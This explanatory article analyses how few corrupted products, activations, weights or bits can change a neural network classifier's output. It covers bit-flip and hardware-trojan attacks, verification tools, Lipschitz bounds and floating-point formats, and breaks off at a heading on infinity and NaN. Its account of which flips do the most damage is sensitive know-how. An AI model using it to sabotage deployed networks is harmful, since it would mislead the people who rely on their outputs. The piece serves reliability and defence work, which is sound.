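# How few corrupted products or activations can change a neural network's output

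## What counts as a corrupted value and as a changed output

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into a thousand kinds of object or handwritten marks into ten digits. It does this almost entirely by multiplication and addition, and a large network needs billions of operations for a single image. Hardware sometimes gets one of these operations wrong. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, a damaged circuit can give the same wrong result every time, and a person with access to the memory or the chip's design can cause errors on purpose. Most wrong values have no effect on the answer, but a few do, and anyone who has to vouch for the hardware needs to know how few it takes to change the answer.

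The smallest number of corrupted products or activations that can change a neural network's output depends on which values one counts and what one accepts as a changed output. Published studies differ on both. For example, "one fault" can mean a single wrong product in one paper and several thousand in another.

### From one product to an answer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number x it receives by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function f. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) writes this as y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The result y, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are called the network's parameters. Inference is running the trained network on an input.

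Suppose one product should be 12 but comes out as 140. Its deviation, the corrupted value minus the correct one, is 128. The hardware adds up the products in a register called the accumulator, so the finished sum is also 128 too high, whatever the other products were. Adding the bias does not change this. Many networks then apply batch normalisation, which Sze and colleagues place mostly between the weighted sum and the activation function. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. These numbers are all fixed during inference, so normalisation scales the deviation by a fixed factor.

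The activation function can remove an error entirely. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without normalisation, a correct sum of −300 and a corrupted sum of −172 both become zero, so the error disappears. If the correct sum is 50 and the corrupted sum is 178, ReLU passes on the full deviation of 128. In many networks, pooling comes next and merges a small block of activations, often 2×2, into one number. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, so a corrupted 178 has no effect if the same block contains a correct 200. Average pooling over a 2×2 block passes on a quarter of the deviation, here 32. Hardware that rounds its results to a coarser number format can also remove a small deviation. Masking is the general term for the disappearance of an error before it reaches the output.

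An error that survives to the next layer spreads, because that layer multiplies the wrong activation by many weights. The last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network outputs the class with the largest score. The margin is the score of the correct or original class minus the score of another class. The output class does not change as long as every margin stays positive.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases. The weights are stored as 4-bit integers. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons sum to −1.0 and 1.0, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. The class scores are 0 and −0.1429, so the first class wins by a margin of 0.1429. Flipping the top bit of the weight from the second hidden neuron to the second score changes the stored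 integer from −1 to 7. The weight and the second score both rise from −0.1429 to 1, so the second class wins. This deviation is eight times the original margin. Flipping any one of the other three bits in that weight only lowers the second score. How far one flipped bit can move a value depends on the number format. The two weights from the first hidden neuron to the scores could take any value without changing the output for this input, because they are multiplied by zero.

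Accelerators, the chips that specialise in this arithmetic, use an array of multiply-accumulate units. Each unit multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the product to a running sum, and then does the same for other neurons and layers. Google's Tensor Processing Unit has 256 × 256 (65,536) such units, which feed 32-bit accumulators, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the units as 8-bit multipliers that produce 16-bit products.

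A hardware trojan is a circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture, without the original designer's knowledge, to make it misbehave. It usually has a trigger, which is activated by some rare event, and a payload, which does the harm. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes payloads that can leak information or drain a battery, but the relevant ones here alter values: weights, the results of the arithmetic, or activations on their way back to memory. A payload and a stray particle that cause the same deviation in the same place have the same effect on the class scores. The difference is that an attacker can choose the place. Networks tolerate small random disturbances rather well, so Lee and colleagues point out that an adversary has to work out which faults are worst for the particular network.

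### What a changed output can mean

The narrowest change in output is a different answer for one input. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, by Li, Hari and colleagues, tests for this by flipping a single bit in a model of the hardware as a network runs, then comparing the answer with that of a fault-free run. If the top class differs, the result is recorded as an "SDC-1", where SDC stands for silent data corruption, a wrong result that arrives without any error signal. An "SDC-5" requires that the new top class was not among the original top five, and two further measures record a shift of more than 10% or 20% in the confidence of the top class. All four measures compare the result with the fault-free run rather than the true label, so a fault that turns a wrong answer into a right one also counts as a corruption.

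Fault-injection experiments measure the share of random faults that change the network's answer. That rate hardly matters for finding the minimum number of corrupted values that can change an answer. If one injection in 3,000 changes the answer, and that injection corrupted a single product, then a single product was enough for that input.

A second group of studies measures accuracy over a whole test set. *Ares*, a framework for injecting faults into networks, relates the fault rate to the model's accuracy. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) summarises a bit-flip attack that looks for the few stored bits whose reversal lowers accuracy most. Accuracy is poorly suited to detecting a single wrong answer, because one changed answer in a test set of 10,000 images moves it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

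The third outcome is that the network gets selected inputs wrong but all others right. Two attacks in the survey by Khalid and colleagues are designed to cause this. The gradient descent attack alters a chosen set of parameters so that the network gets one particular input wrong, while limiting the damage to other inputs. The fault sneaking attack does the same with an optimisation method that also keeps the total change to the parameters small.

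These outcomes need different numbers of corrupted values, and some relations between those numbers follow by logic alone. A change that ruins accuracy also changes the answer for many single inputs, so the number of values it corrupts is an upper limit on the minimum needed for any one of those inputs. A change that causes one wrong answer, however, need not affect the rest of the test set. Requiring the other inputs to stay correct can raise the minimum but never lower it. This requirement matters for attacks that alter stored weights, because every input uses those weights. A payload that is active during only one inference doesn't affect other inputs, so it may need fewer corrupted values than the stealthy weight attacks used.

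A changed output is targeted if the new class was chosen beforehand, and untargeted if any class other than the original will do. With a thousand classes, each input has 999 possible targets, and the minimum number of corrupted values for an untargeted change is the smallest of the 999 targeted minimums. With two classes, as in the example above, targeted and untargeted changes are the same. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Khalid and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that achieves a particular misclassification, but an untargeted attack as one that aims only to maximise the prediction error, so the second term covers both a single wrong answer and a fall in accuracy. Their single bias attack shows how the categories can overlap. It raises the output-layer bias of the class the attacker wants, which is a targeted change for a given input. But the raised bias stays in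 place for later inputs, and if it is large enough, every input ends up in that class. Accuracy on a test set with ten equally frequent classes would then be 10%.

### Why an attack and a proof bound the minimum from opposite sides

The corruption count, k, is the number of values of a stated kind that are wrong during one inference. Four flipped bits in the same weight count as one corrupted weight. The count means little without a fault model, which is the assumption about what a fault can do to a value. For example, changing the output may take fewer corrupted products if a fault can set a product to any number than if it can only force the product to zero.

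For a fixed input, kind of value and fault model, if corrupting some number of values can change the network's answer, there is a smallest such number. Changing the answer with k corrupted values shows that this minimum is at most k. This upper bound holds even if the search was crude, and a better search can only lower it. Finding twenty bits whose corruption changes the answer does not show that nineteen would be too few, and 3,000 random injections that leave the answer unchanged establish very little about the injections nobody tried.

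A lower bound requires a proof that covers every possible set of k changes. If none of them can change the answer, the minimum is at least k + 1. Occasionally the upper and lower bounds are equal. In the two-class network of Zhang and colleagues, changing one weight was enough, and zero changes leave the answer the same, so the minimum is exactly one. The same reasoning applies whenever the upper bound is one, but showing that a larger upper bound is the minimum requires a proof that fewer changes are not enough.

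There are too many possible corruptions to check one at a time. Zhang and colleagues let an adversary alter m parameters and flip up to n bits in each. For a network with K parameters of Q bits, there are C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))^m ways to alter exactly m parameters, where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from K. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.5 million weights. Stored in 8 bits each, they allow 204 million single flips and about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations of two flips in different weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

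Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a parameter with an interval containing every value the allowed flips could produce, then carries the interval through the layers to get a range for each class score. If the original class has the highest score throughout the range, none of the allowed flips to that parameter can change the output, so one calculation covers them all. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the ranges are wider than the values the network can really reach, and an exact but slower optimisation method decides the case. Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, for handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance, with weights of 4 to 8 bits and up to 4 flipped bits. By default they allow one altered parameter, so a successful proof shows that at least two must be altered to change the output, for inputs in the tested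 region and flips of the permitted number of bits. The proof does not automatically extend to a fault that can write any value into the parameter, and it applies to parameters, not products.

### Converting weights, activations and biases into products

Most attack studies count altered weights, bits or biases, but someone assessing arithmetic hardware usually wants the number of wrong products. How to convert one count to the other depends on the layer.

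A convolutional layer slides small filters across a two-dimensional map of activations, and each filter uses the same weights at every position to produce its own output map, or channel. With 3×3 filters, 64 output channels and maps of 56×56 positions, each weight enters 56 × 56 = 3,136 products, one for each position in its filter's output map. Each activation enters 9 × 64 = 576 products, because each of the 64 filters covers it at nine positions. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every incoming activation, so each weight enters one product per network input and each activation enters as many products as the layer has outputs. In the final layer of a thousand-class network, each activation therefore enters a thousand products, one in each class score.

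| Wrong value | 3×3 convolution, 64 output channels, 56×56 map | Fully connected layer with M outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 1 product, in 1 sum | 1 product, in 1 sum |
| One weight | up to 3,136 products, in the sums of one channel | 1 product, in 1 sum |
| One activation | up to 576 products, across all 64 channels | M products, one in each sum |
| One bias | one wrong addend in each of 3,136 sums | one wrong addend in 1 sum |

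The figures are per image and assume that the filter moves one position at a time and that a border of zeros keeps the map the same size. They are upper limits. An activation in the corner of the map lies under four window positions instead of nine, so it enters only 256 products. A wrong weight multiplied by a zero activation still gives the correct product, zero, and there can be many zero activations after ReLU.

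*MPNA* (2018), an accelerator design, calls the number of multiply-accumulate operations that use a value its reuse factor. It finds the same split, with considerable reuse of every kind of data in convolutional layers but only one use of each weight per sample in fully connected layers. Averages over a whole network hide this difference. Sze and colleagues count 15.5 billion multiply-accumulate operations per image for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, or about 112 per weight. But each weight in its three fully connected layers is used once per image, and the convolutional weights are used far more often than the average. Processing images in a batch multiplies the uses of every weight by the number of images.

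A wrong convolutional weight changes each product it enters by the weight's own deviation times the local activation. Someone who could set 3,136 such products separately could reproduce those changes, and also make changes that no single wrong weight could produce. A successful attack on one weight used in 3,136 products therefore shows that freely setting 3,136 products in that layer is enough to change the output, but not that setting one product is enough.

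In fully connected layers, parameter changes correspond much more closely to corrupted products. Raising a bias by some amount has exactly the same effect, on a given input, as increasing one product in the same sum by that amount. A successful attack on a single output bias therefore also shows that one wrong product can change the answer, provided that the hardware can represent a product that large. For a weight, the required change depends on the activation. For example, to shift a product by 10 when the activation is 0.1, the weight has to change by 100.

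### Faults that act once and faults that stay

A flipped bit can corrupt one product or thousands, depending on where it is. The datapath consists of the multipliers, the adders and the small registers between them, which hold each value only briefly. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) describes a transient fault as one that flips the contents of a register for a few cycles, typically one. If the register feeds one multiplier, the multiplier reads the wrong value once and produces one wrong product. If the register holds a running sum, that sum is wrong, which has the same effect as adding one wrong value to it.

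Buffers and memories hold values so that the hardware can read them again. Each multiply-accumulate operation needs a weight, an activation and the running sum so far, and fetching all three from main memory every time would be very slow. According to Sze and colleagues, AlexNet, an older image classifier, would need nearly 3 billion main memory accesses per image without reuse, and perfect reuse on the chip could cut this to 61 million. Each main memory access would then serve nearly fifty operand accesses on average, and a value corrupted during that access would be wrong in all its later uses.

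Chip designs differ in what they keep close to the multipliers. A weight-stationary design holds a weight in place while the activations stream past, so a bit flip in that weight's register corrupts every later product until the next weight replaces it. An output-stationary design holds the running sum in place, so a flip there corrupts one sum. A transient fault outside a memory can also affect more than one product. When a chip broadcasts an activation to many units at once, an error upstream of the branching point reaches all of them in a single cycle.

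Reliability studies often leave memory out. *Thales* (2022) considers only single-bit errors in flip-flops, the storage elements of registers, uses these to represent errors in the logic as well, and assumes that error-correcting codes or parity bits protect the larger memories. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) makes a similar assumption about memory and allows at most one fault per execution in its main experiments, because such faults are rare compared with the short time an inference takes. The one-fault limit is reasonable for cosmic rays, but a payload can act as often as its builder likes. Memory codes also offer little help against wrong products, because the memory stores a wrong product with a valid code, just as it would a correct one.

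Security studies mostly concern corrupted weights in main memory. Inference hardware does not normally rewrite its weights, so, as Lee and colleagues note, corrupted bits can affect every later request unless something detects them. One such bit in a convolutional weight of the example layer can make up to 3,136 products wrong for each image. A permanently faulty multiplier also produces errors in image after image, but it corrupts whichever products the chip's schedule sends through it, and these can belong to many different weights.

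## Computing the minimum number of changes from the gap between class scores

In most classifiers, a fully connected layer produces the class scores, with no ReLU or pooling afterwards to mask an error. For this last layer, a short calculation gives the smallest number of wrong products or activations that can change the predicted class. This number is much harder to find for hidden layers, where the general guarantees are often too weak to rule out that a single wrong value could change the prediction.

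### Wrong products in the last layer

The score of class c is z_c = w_c1·a_1 + w_c2·a_2 + … + w_cn·a_n + b_c, where a_1 to a_n are the activations that enter the layer, w_cj is the weight from activation j to class c, and b_c is the bias. Suppose the network's original answer is class y, with a margin of m = z_y − z_t over another class t. If one product in t's sum is too high by d, z_t rises by d and the other scores stay the same, so t overtakes y when d > m. If one product in y's sum is too low by more than m, y also falls behind t, although a third class may then have the highest score. One wrong product is therefore enough to change the answer if its error can exceed the margin.

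If no deviation can be larger than D, then k wrong products move the gap by at most kD, so reaching t takes at least m/D wrong products, rounded up. With a margin of 10 and deviations of up to 3, it takes at least four. With a margin of 9, three products can produce only a tie, and the result depends on the tie rule. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives ties to the lowest-numbered class, as do Zhang and colleagues.

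This bound is often exact. Each product belongs to a single class's sum, so raising products in t's sum doesn't raise any other class's score. If a fault can raise any of these products by D, the minimum number of changes needed to make the network output t is the smallest k for which kD is greater than m, as long as the sum has that many products. For an untargeted change, m is the margin over the runner-up. In practice, the hard part is determining D, which depends on the number format.

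### Sorting activations by how far they close the gap

Unlike a corrupted product, a corrupted activation enters every class's score. If activation j is off by d, the score of class c changes by w_cj·d, so the score of t minus the score of y changes by (w_tj − w_yj)d. If the activation has the same weight for both classes, no error in it can change their order.

Suppose a fault can set the activation to anything between a lower and an upper limit. The gain for t is proportional to d, so it is largest at the upper limit if the activation's weight is larger for t than for y, and at the lower limit if the weight is smaller for t. Gains from different activations add up because the layer is a sum, so k wrong activations can raise t's score relative to y's by at most the sum of the k largest gains. Sorting the gains from largest to smallest and adding them until the total exceeds m gives the minimum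 number of changes for this pair of classes. *FocusBranch* (2026), a method for proving that a few changed pixels cannot fool an image classifier, uses the same calculation. It bounds the network's output with a linear function, and the worst case for that function is the sum of the largest pixel contributions.

With two classes, the sorted count is the exact minimum. With more classes, repeating the procedure for every class other than y and taking the smallest count gives the exact minimum for an untargeted change. That many changes is enough because once some class t overtakes y, the answer is no longer y, even if a third class ends up first. No smaller number works, because the answer can change to t only if t overtakes y, which takes at least as many changes as the procedure gives for t.

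For a targeted change, the count is only a lower bound. The target's score has to exceed the score of every other class, not just y, and the activation changes that raise it most relative to y's score may raise a third class's score even more.

### An example with three classes

Take a last layer with four activations, three classes and no biases:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
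| Activation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | |
| Weight for A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Weight for B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight for C | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is A, with a margin of 2 over B and 4 over C. Suppose first that a fault can set an activation to anything from 0 to 6. B's weights minus A's are (−0.5, −1, 1.5, 0). Lowering the first activation to 0 gains B 1 point on A, lowering the second to 0 also gains 1, raising the third to 6 gains 9, and changing the fourth gains nothing. The gain of 9 exceeds the margin of 2, so one wrong activation is enough to change the answer. Even raising the third activation to only 1.5 makes B the answer, with scores of 3.25 for A, 3.5 for B and 0.75 for C.

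For C, the weight differences from A are (−1.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the largest gains are 3, 2.5, 6 and 1.5. The third activation's gain of 6 is larger than the margin of 4, so sorting gives a count of one. But raising the third activation to x makes B's score 2 + x and C's 0.5x, so C can never pass B this way. None of the other three activations can bring C level with A alone, so C needs at least two changes. Two are enough, because setting the first activation to 0 and the second to 4 gives A, B and C scores of 3.5, −0.5 and 4.

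Suppose instead that faults can only force activations to zero. C then gains 3 from the first activation and 1.5 from the fourth. Zeroing the second would put C further behind A, and the third is already zero. Neither gain alone closes the gap of 4, but together they come to 4.5. Zeroing the first and fourth activations gives scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, so C wins. B, the original runner-up, gains 1 from the first activation and 1 from the second, which only brings it level with A. If ties go to the class listed first, B cannot win however many activations are zeroed, so the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach.

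The minimum changes again when we count wrong products instead of wrong activations. Suppose the multiplier that computes C's product receives the second activation as 6 instead of 1, while every other multiplier receives it correctly. C's score rises by 5, to 5, so C wins with one wrong product, although no single wrong activation could make C win.

| What a fault can do | Fewest for B | Fewest for C | Fewest for any change |
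|---|---|---|---|
| Set an activation to 0–6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Force an activation to zero | impossible | 2 | 2 |
| Make one multiplier read an activation as 0–6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force a product to zero | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last row shows that a targeted count can exceed the pairwise bound. Zeroing A's products of 2 and 1.5 and C's product of −1 puts C ahead of A, but B is still ahead of both, so the fault also has to zero B's product of 1.5.

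One can find the exact targeted minimum for activations by checking every set of k activations, starting with k equal to the sorted count. Checking whether some permitted values for a set put the target above all other classes is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The main obstacle is the number of sets. A layer with 2,048 activations has about 2.1 million pairs, which is manageable, but 1.4 billion triples.

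### Why hidden layers need a different argument

Sorting fails in hidden layers because the combined effect of several errors is no longer the sum of their separate effects. For example, a later neuron might compute ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 5), where both activations should be 0. Raising only one of them to 4 has no effect because the sum stays negative, but raising both to 4 produces an output of 3. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum, as when two raised activations fall into the same max-pooling block and only the larger one is kept.

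One way around this is to bound how much the later layers can amplify any error. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Let k activations in a hidden layer be wrong, each by at most D. The squared changes add up to at most kD², so the activations have moved by a distance of at most √k·D, and the class scores by at most L·√k·D. To see how much of this can go into the gap between two scores, let one score fall by x and the other rise by x. The distance is then √2·x and the gap changes by 2x, which is √2 times the distance. No other way of splitting the change does better. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·√k·D, and the answer can change only if this is at least m. Solving for k gives:

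k ≥ m² / (2L²D²)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change an image's predicted class. The formula above applies this inequality to hidden activations instead of pixels.

With a margin of 10, a Lipschitz constant of 20 and deviations of up to 6, the bound is 100 / (2 × 400 × 36), or about 0.0035. Rounded up to one, it shows only that changing the answer takes at least one wrong activation, which is trivially true. To prove that one wrong activation is not enough, the Lipschitz constant would have to be below about 1.18, or the margin above about 170.

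A constant L of 20 isn't large. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, and for three layers with constants of 2.7 that product is already about 20. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying these norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the worst direction for the next, which is rarely true. In an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant for changes to the input. They based the estimate on the steepest slopes they could find, so the real discrepancy may be smaller. The bound on k depends on the square of L, so an L that is 40 times too large makes the bound 1,600 times too small.

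Treating each pair of classes separately improves the bound somewhat. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that replaces √2·L with the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a similar method, in which each pair has its own constant that limits how fast the margin between the two classes can change. The pairwise bound still loses a lot of precision. In the three-class example with faults that force zeros, the margin over C is 4, the weight difference has a length of about 1.94 and the largest deviation is 3. This gives k ≥ 0.47, so at least one fault is needed, while sorting gives the correct answer of two.

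Some networks have a small Lipschitz constant by design. With L = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound becomes 100/72, or about 1.4, which proves that one wrong activation is not enough. Dividing the final weights by 20 would not achieve this, because it would also cut the margin from 10 to 0.5. Training has to raise the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a network with L = 1 and still lose it within a far smaller distance, and that a network with L = 1 gives guarantees close to zero unless its training rewards large margins.

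Wrong products need a different formula from wrong activations. Wrong activations are separate coordinates, so k of them move the layer by at most √k·D. Errors in products within the same sum add up, so k of them can make that sum wrong by kD. ReLU doesn't amplify the error, so the corresponding bound for products is k ≥ m / (√2·L·D), without the squares. Whenever the activation formula gives a number above one, the product formula gives a smaller number, so using the activation formula for products would overestimate how many wrong products are needed to change the output.

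### Guarantees for crashed and arbitrarily faulty neurons

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) studies the same problem by treating a network as a distributed system whose neurons can fail independently. A crashed neuron sends zero, while a Byzantine neuron, a term from distributed computing, can send any value. The network has a single output that approximates some function to within ε′, and its user can accept an error of up to ε. The slack, ε − ε′, corresponds to the margin in a classifier.

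Their first result is that no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron if the value it can send is unlimited, because a neuron in the last hidden layer can then push the output arbitrarily far, whatever the other neurons contribute. This also applies to classifiers, except that a fault in a particular neuron may be harmless if it can go in only one direction. In the three-class example, raising the first activation without limit only helps A, because A gives it the largest weight. An unlimited fault in the third activation would always be enough to change the predicted class.

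For crashes, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui start with a network that has one hidden layer and activations between 0 and 1. A crash then changes the output by at most the neuron's outgoing weight. If ε is the acceptable error, ε′ the actual error and w_m the largest outgoing weight, the network tolerates any (ε − ε′)/w_m crashes, rounded down. With an acceptable error of 0.1, an actual error of 0.04 and a largest weight of 0.02, it tolerates three crashes. They call the bound tight, but their argument relies on the crashed neurons all having the largest weight and an activation near 1 on an input where the approximation is already at its worst. Many networks have no such input and tolerate more crashes than the formula gives.

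To apply this to a classifier, one can treat the gap between two class scores as the single output, with the differences between the two classes' weights as its weights. Then k crashes cannot close a margin of m if k times the largest weight difference times the largest activation is below m. In the three-class example, the largest difference for C is 1.5 and the largest activation is 3. Their product, 4.5, exceeds the margin of 4, so the formula cannot rule out that a single crash closes it. Sorting can rule this out because it uses each activation's own weight difference. The difference of 1.5 belongs to an activation of 2, and the activation of 3 has a difference of only 0.5, so the products are 3 and 1.5.

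For deeper networks, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui trace the error forward through the layers. If neurons in layer l fail, each later layer multiplies the error by at most the product of the Lipschitz constant K of the activation function, the largest weight into that layer, and the number of working neurons in it. The last set of weights multiplies the error once more. The network tolerates the failures if the total over all layers stays below the slack. The bound can grow quickly with the number of layers the error passes through. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons, weights of up to 0.5 and the sigmoid activation function, for which K is 1/4. A deviation of 1 in one neuron of the last hidden layer moves the output by at most 0.5. For the same deviation in the first hidden layer, the bound is 0.25² × 50 × 50 × 0.5, or about 78, although the output should lie between 0 and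 1.

The proof for deeper networks contains a slip that matters when using the formula. It assumes that a Byzantine neuron sends a value of magnitude at most C, and then treats C as the limit on the resulting error. But if C = 1, a neuron that should send 1 and sends −1 instead is off by 2. Replacing C with D, the largest possible deviation, fixes the proof. The proof then also covers ReLU, for which K = 1, as long as the hardware limits D.

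Their analysis of synapses, the connections between neurons, is closer to the arithmetic of an accelerator. They model a faulty synapse as an unwanted amount added to the receiving neuron's sum, which is also the effect of a wrong product. If the amount is λ, the neuron's activation is off by at most Kλ, and this error then spreads like any other. Their theorem also multiplies the result by the largest weight of the faulty layer. That would be correct for an error in the value before the weight multiplies it, but not for an error in the product. The calculation for wrong products should omit this factor, because it makes the network look safer than it is when the weights are below 1.

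The later paper *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) considers random failures instead of the worst case. It bounds the output error when each neuron crashes at random with a small probability, assuming that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly. This is a sensible model for ageing hardware, but it is of little use for finding the smallest harmful corruption, because a network can survive nearly every random set of crashes and still fail when one particular pair of neurons crashes.

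### Verifying a particular network

Multiplying worst cases ignores most of the details of a particular network. Verification tools use more of those details to calculate which scores the network can produce under the permitted faults. Most of these tools handle changed inputs, but the layers after a hidden layer form a smaller network whose inputs are the hidden activations. A tool that can prove that changing any k pixels won't change the answer can therefore, in principle, prove the same for any k activations.

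The difficulty is again the number of sets to check. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces this number by checking larger sets that contain many small ones. For example, seven activations form 21 pairs, but seven well-chosen triples contain all of them. If no triple can change the answer when its three activations vary freely, no pair can either. If a triple fails the test, its pairs may still be harmless, so they need separate checks.

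Exact methods encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Wrong activations and products are fairly easy to include. Each value that a fault might corrupt gets an unknown deviation and a yes/no variable that forces the deviation to zero unless the value is marked as corrupted. The solver looks for the smallest number of values marked as corrupted that lets the target class beat every other class. If it finishes, the result is the exact minimum, targeted or untargeted. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

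Wrong weights are harder to handle in principle than wrong products. A deviation in a product adds a term to a sum, but a weight multiplies an activation. If earlier weights are also uncertain, that activation is unknown too, so the constraints contain products of two unknowns and are no longer linear. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds however narrow the uncertainty in each weight, and even for networks without activation functions, for which ordinary verification is easy. But in Wurm's proof, many weights vary at once and some are used in two places. The preprint leaves open how hard the problem is when only one weight is uncertain.

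Bit flips avoid this obstacle because a stored weight has only finitely many possible values, and the solver can choose among them with yes/no variables. BFAVerifier does this in its exact stage, but it also has a faster interval stage. Zhang and colleagues found that on 8-bit networks, the interval stage took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with about 488 for checking every flipped value separately, and proved almost exactly the same parameters safe.

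BFAVerifier checked six small 8-bit networks for handwritten digits on 20 images each, allowing one flipped bit anywhere in the parameters. In 69 of the 120 cases, it found a flip that changes the answer, and in the other 51 it proved that none exists. Since these networks are fully connected, each harmful flip makes exactly one product or one bias wrong, so the minimum for those 69 cases is a single wrong value in a sum. The 51 proofs cover only the deviations that one flipped bit can cause.

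Larger networks were not consistently safer or less safe than smaller ones. No single-bit flip changed the answer of the network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons on any of 20 images, while the network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on all 20. For two networks with 100 neurons per layer, in 4-bit and 8-bit versions, flipping one or two bits in any one parameter could not change the answer on any of the 20 images tested for each. When Zhang and colleagues allowed four flipped bits in the same parameter, one of the 8-bit cases failed. The proofs took about twelve minutes per image.

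The aircraft collision-avoidance networks were far more fragile. The tool had to prove a safety property for a whole region of inputs, and in 133 of 165 tasks it found a change to one parameter that violates the property somewhere in the region. It completed the proof in only 14 tasks and ran out of time after an hour in the other 18. Zhang and colleagues also ran the interval stage on networks with up to 6 million parameters, but they tested only a random sample of 100 weights and at most 100 biases per layer.

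## How large one corrupted value can be in each number format

In the last layer, one wrong product can change the answer if its deviation exceeds the margin. The largest possible deviation depends mainly on the format in which the hardware holds the number. Flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in some formats, but into no more than 3 in a common 4-bit format.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

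A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent that sets a power of two, and a mantissa that holds the binary digits after a leading 1. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) gives the value of a 32-bit number (FP32) as (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m, where s is the sign bit, e the stored exponent and m the mantissa. Subtracting 127 lets the eight exponent bits represent negative powers as well as positive ones.

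FP32 adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which makes the stored exponent 254 and changes the number to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The result is the same in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32 and shortens the mantissa. FP16 has only five exponent bits and adds 15 instead of 127, so 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14. Flipping the top bit adds 16, which changes the number to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

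The two common 8-bit floating-point formats are FP8 E5M2 and FP8 E4M3. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, and flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, as in FP16. E4M3 has four exponent bits and an exponent bias of 7, so the same flip raises the stored exponent from 6 to 14 and changes 0.5 to 128.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest finite value | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit | 1.0 after the same flip |
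|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | infinity |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | infinity |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 32,768 | infinity |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 32,768 | infinity |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 128 | 256 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Flips in the other fields change a value much less. A sign flip changes a number by twice its magnitude, and a flip of the top mantissa bit turns 0.5 into 0.75. *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) reports the same ranking for random flips in the weights of networks for image classification, object detection and segmentation. Exponent errors did the most damage, sign errors did less, and the networks tolerated mantissa errors well.

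Suppose the top exponent bit flips in a weight of 0.5, with an activation of 0.05 and a margin of 20. In FP16, the flip raises the product by about 1,638, far more than the margin. In E4M3, it raises the product by about 6.4, so it would take four such corrupted weights to change the answer.

### Infinity and NaN

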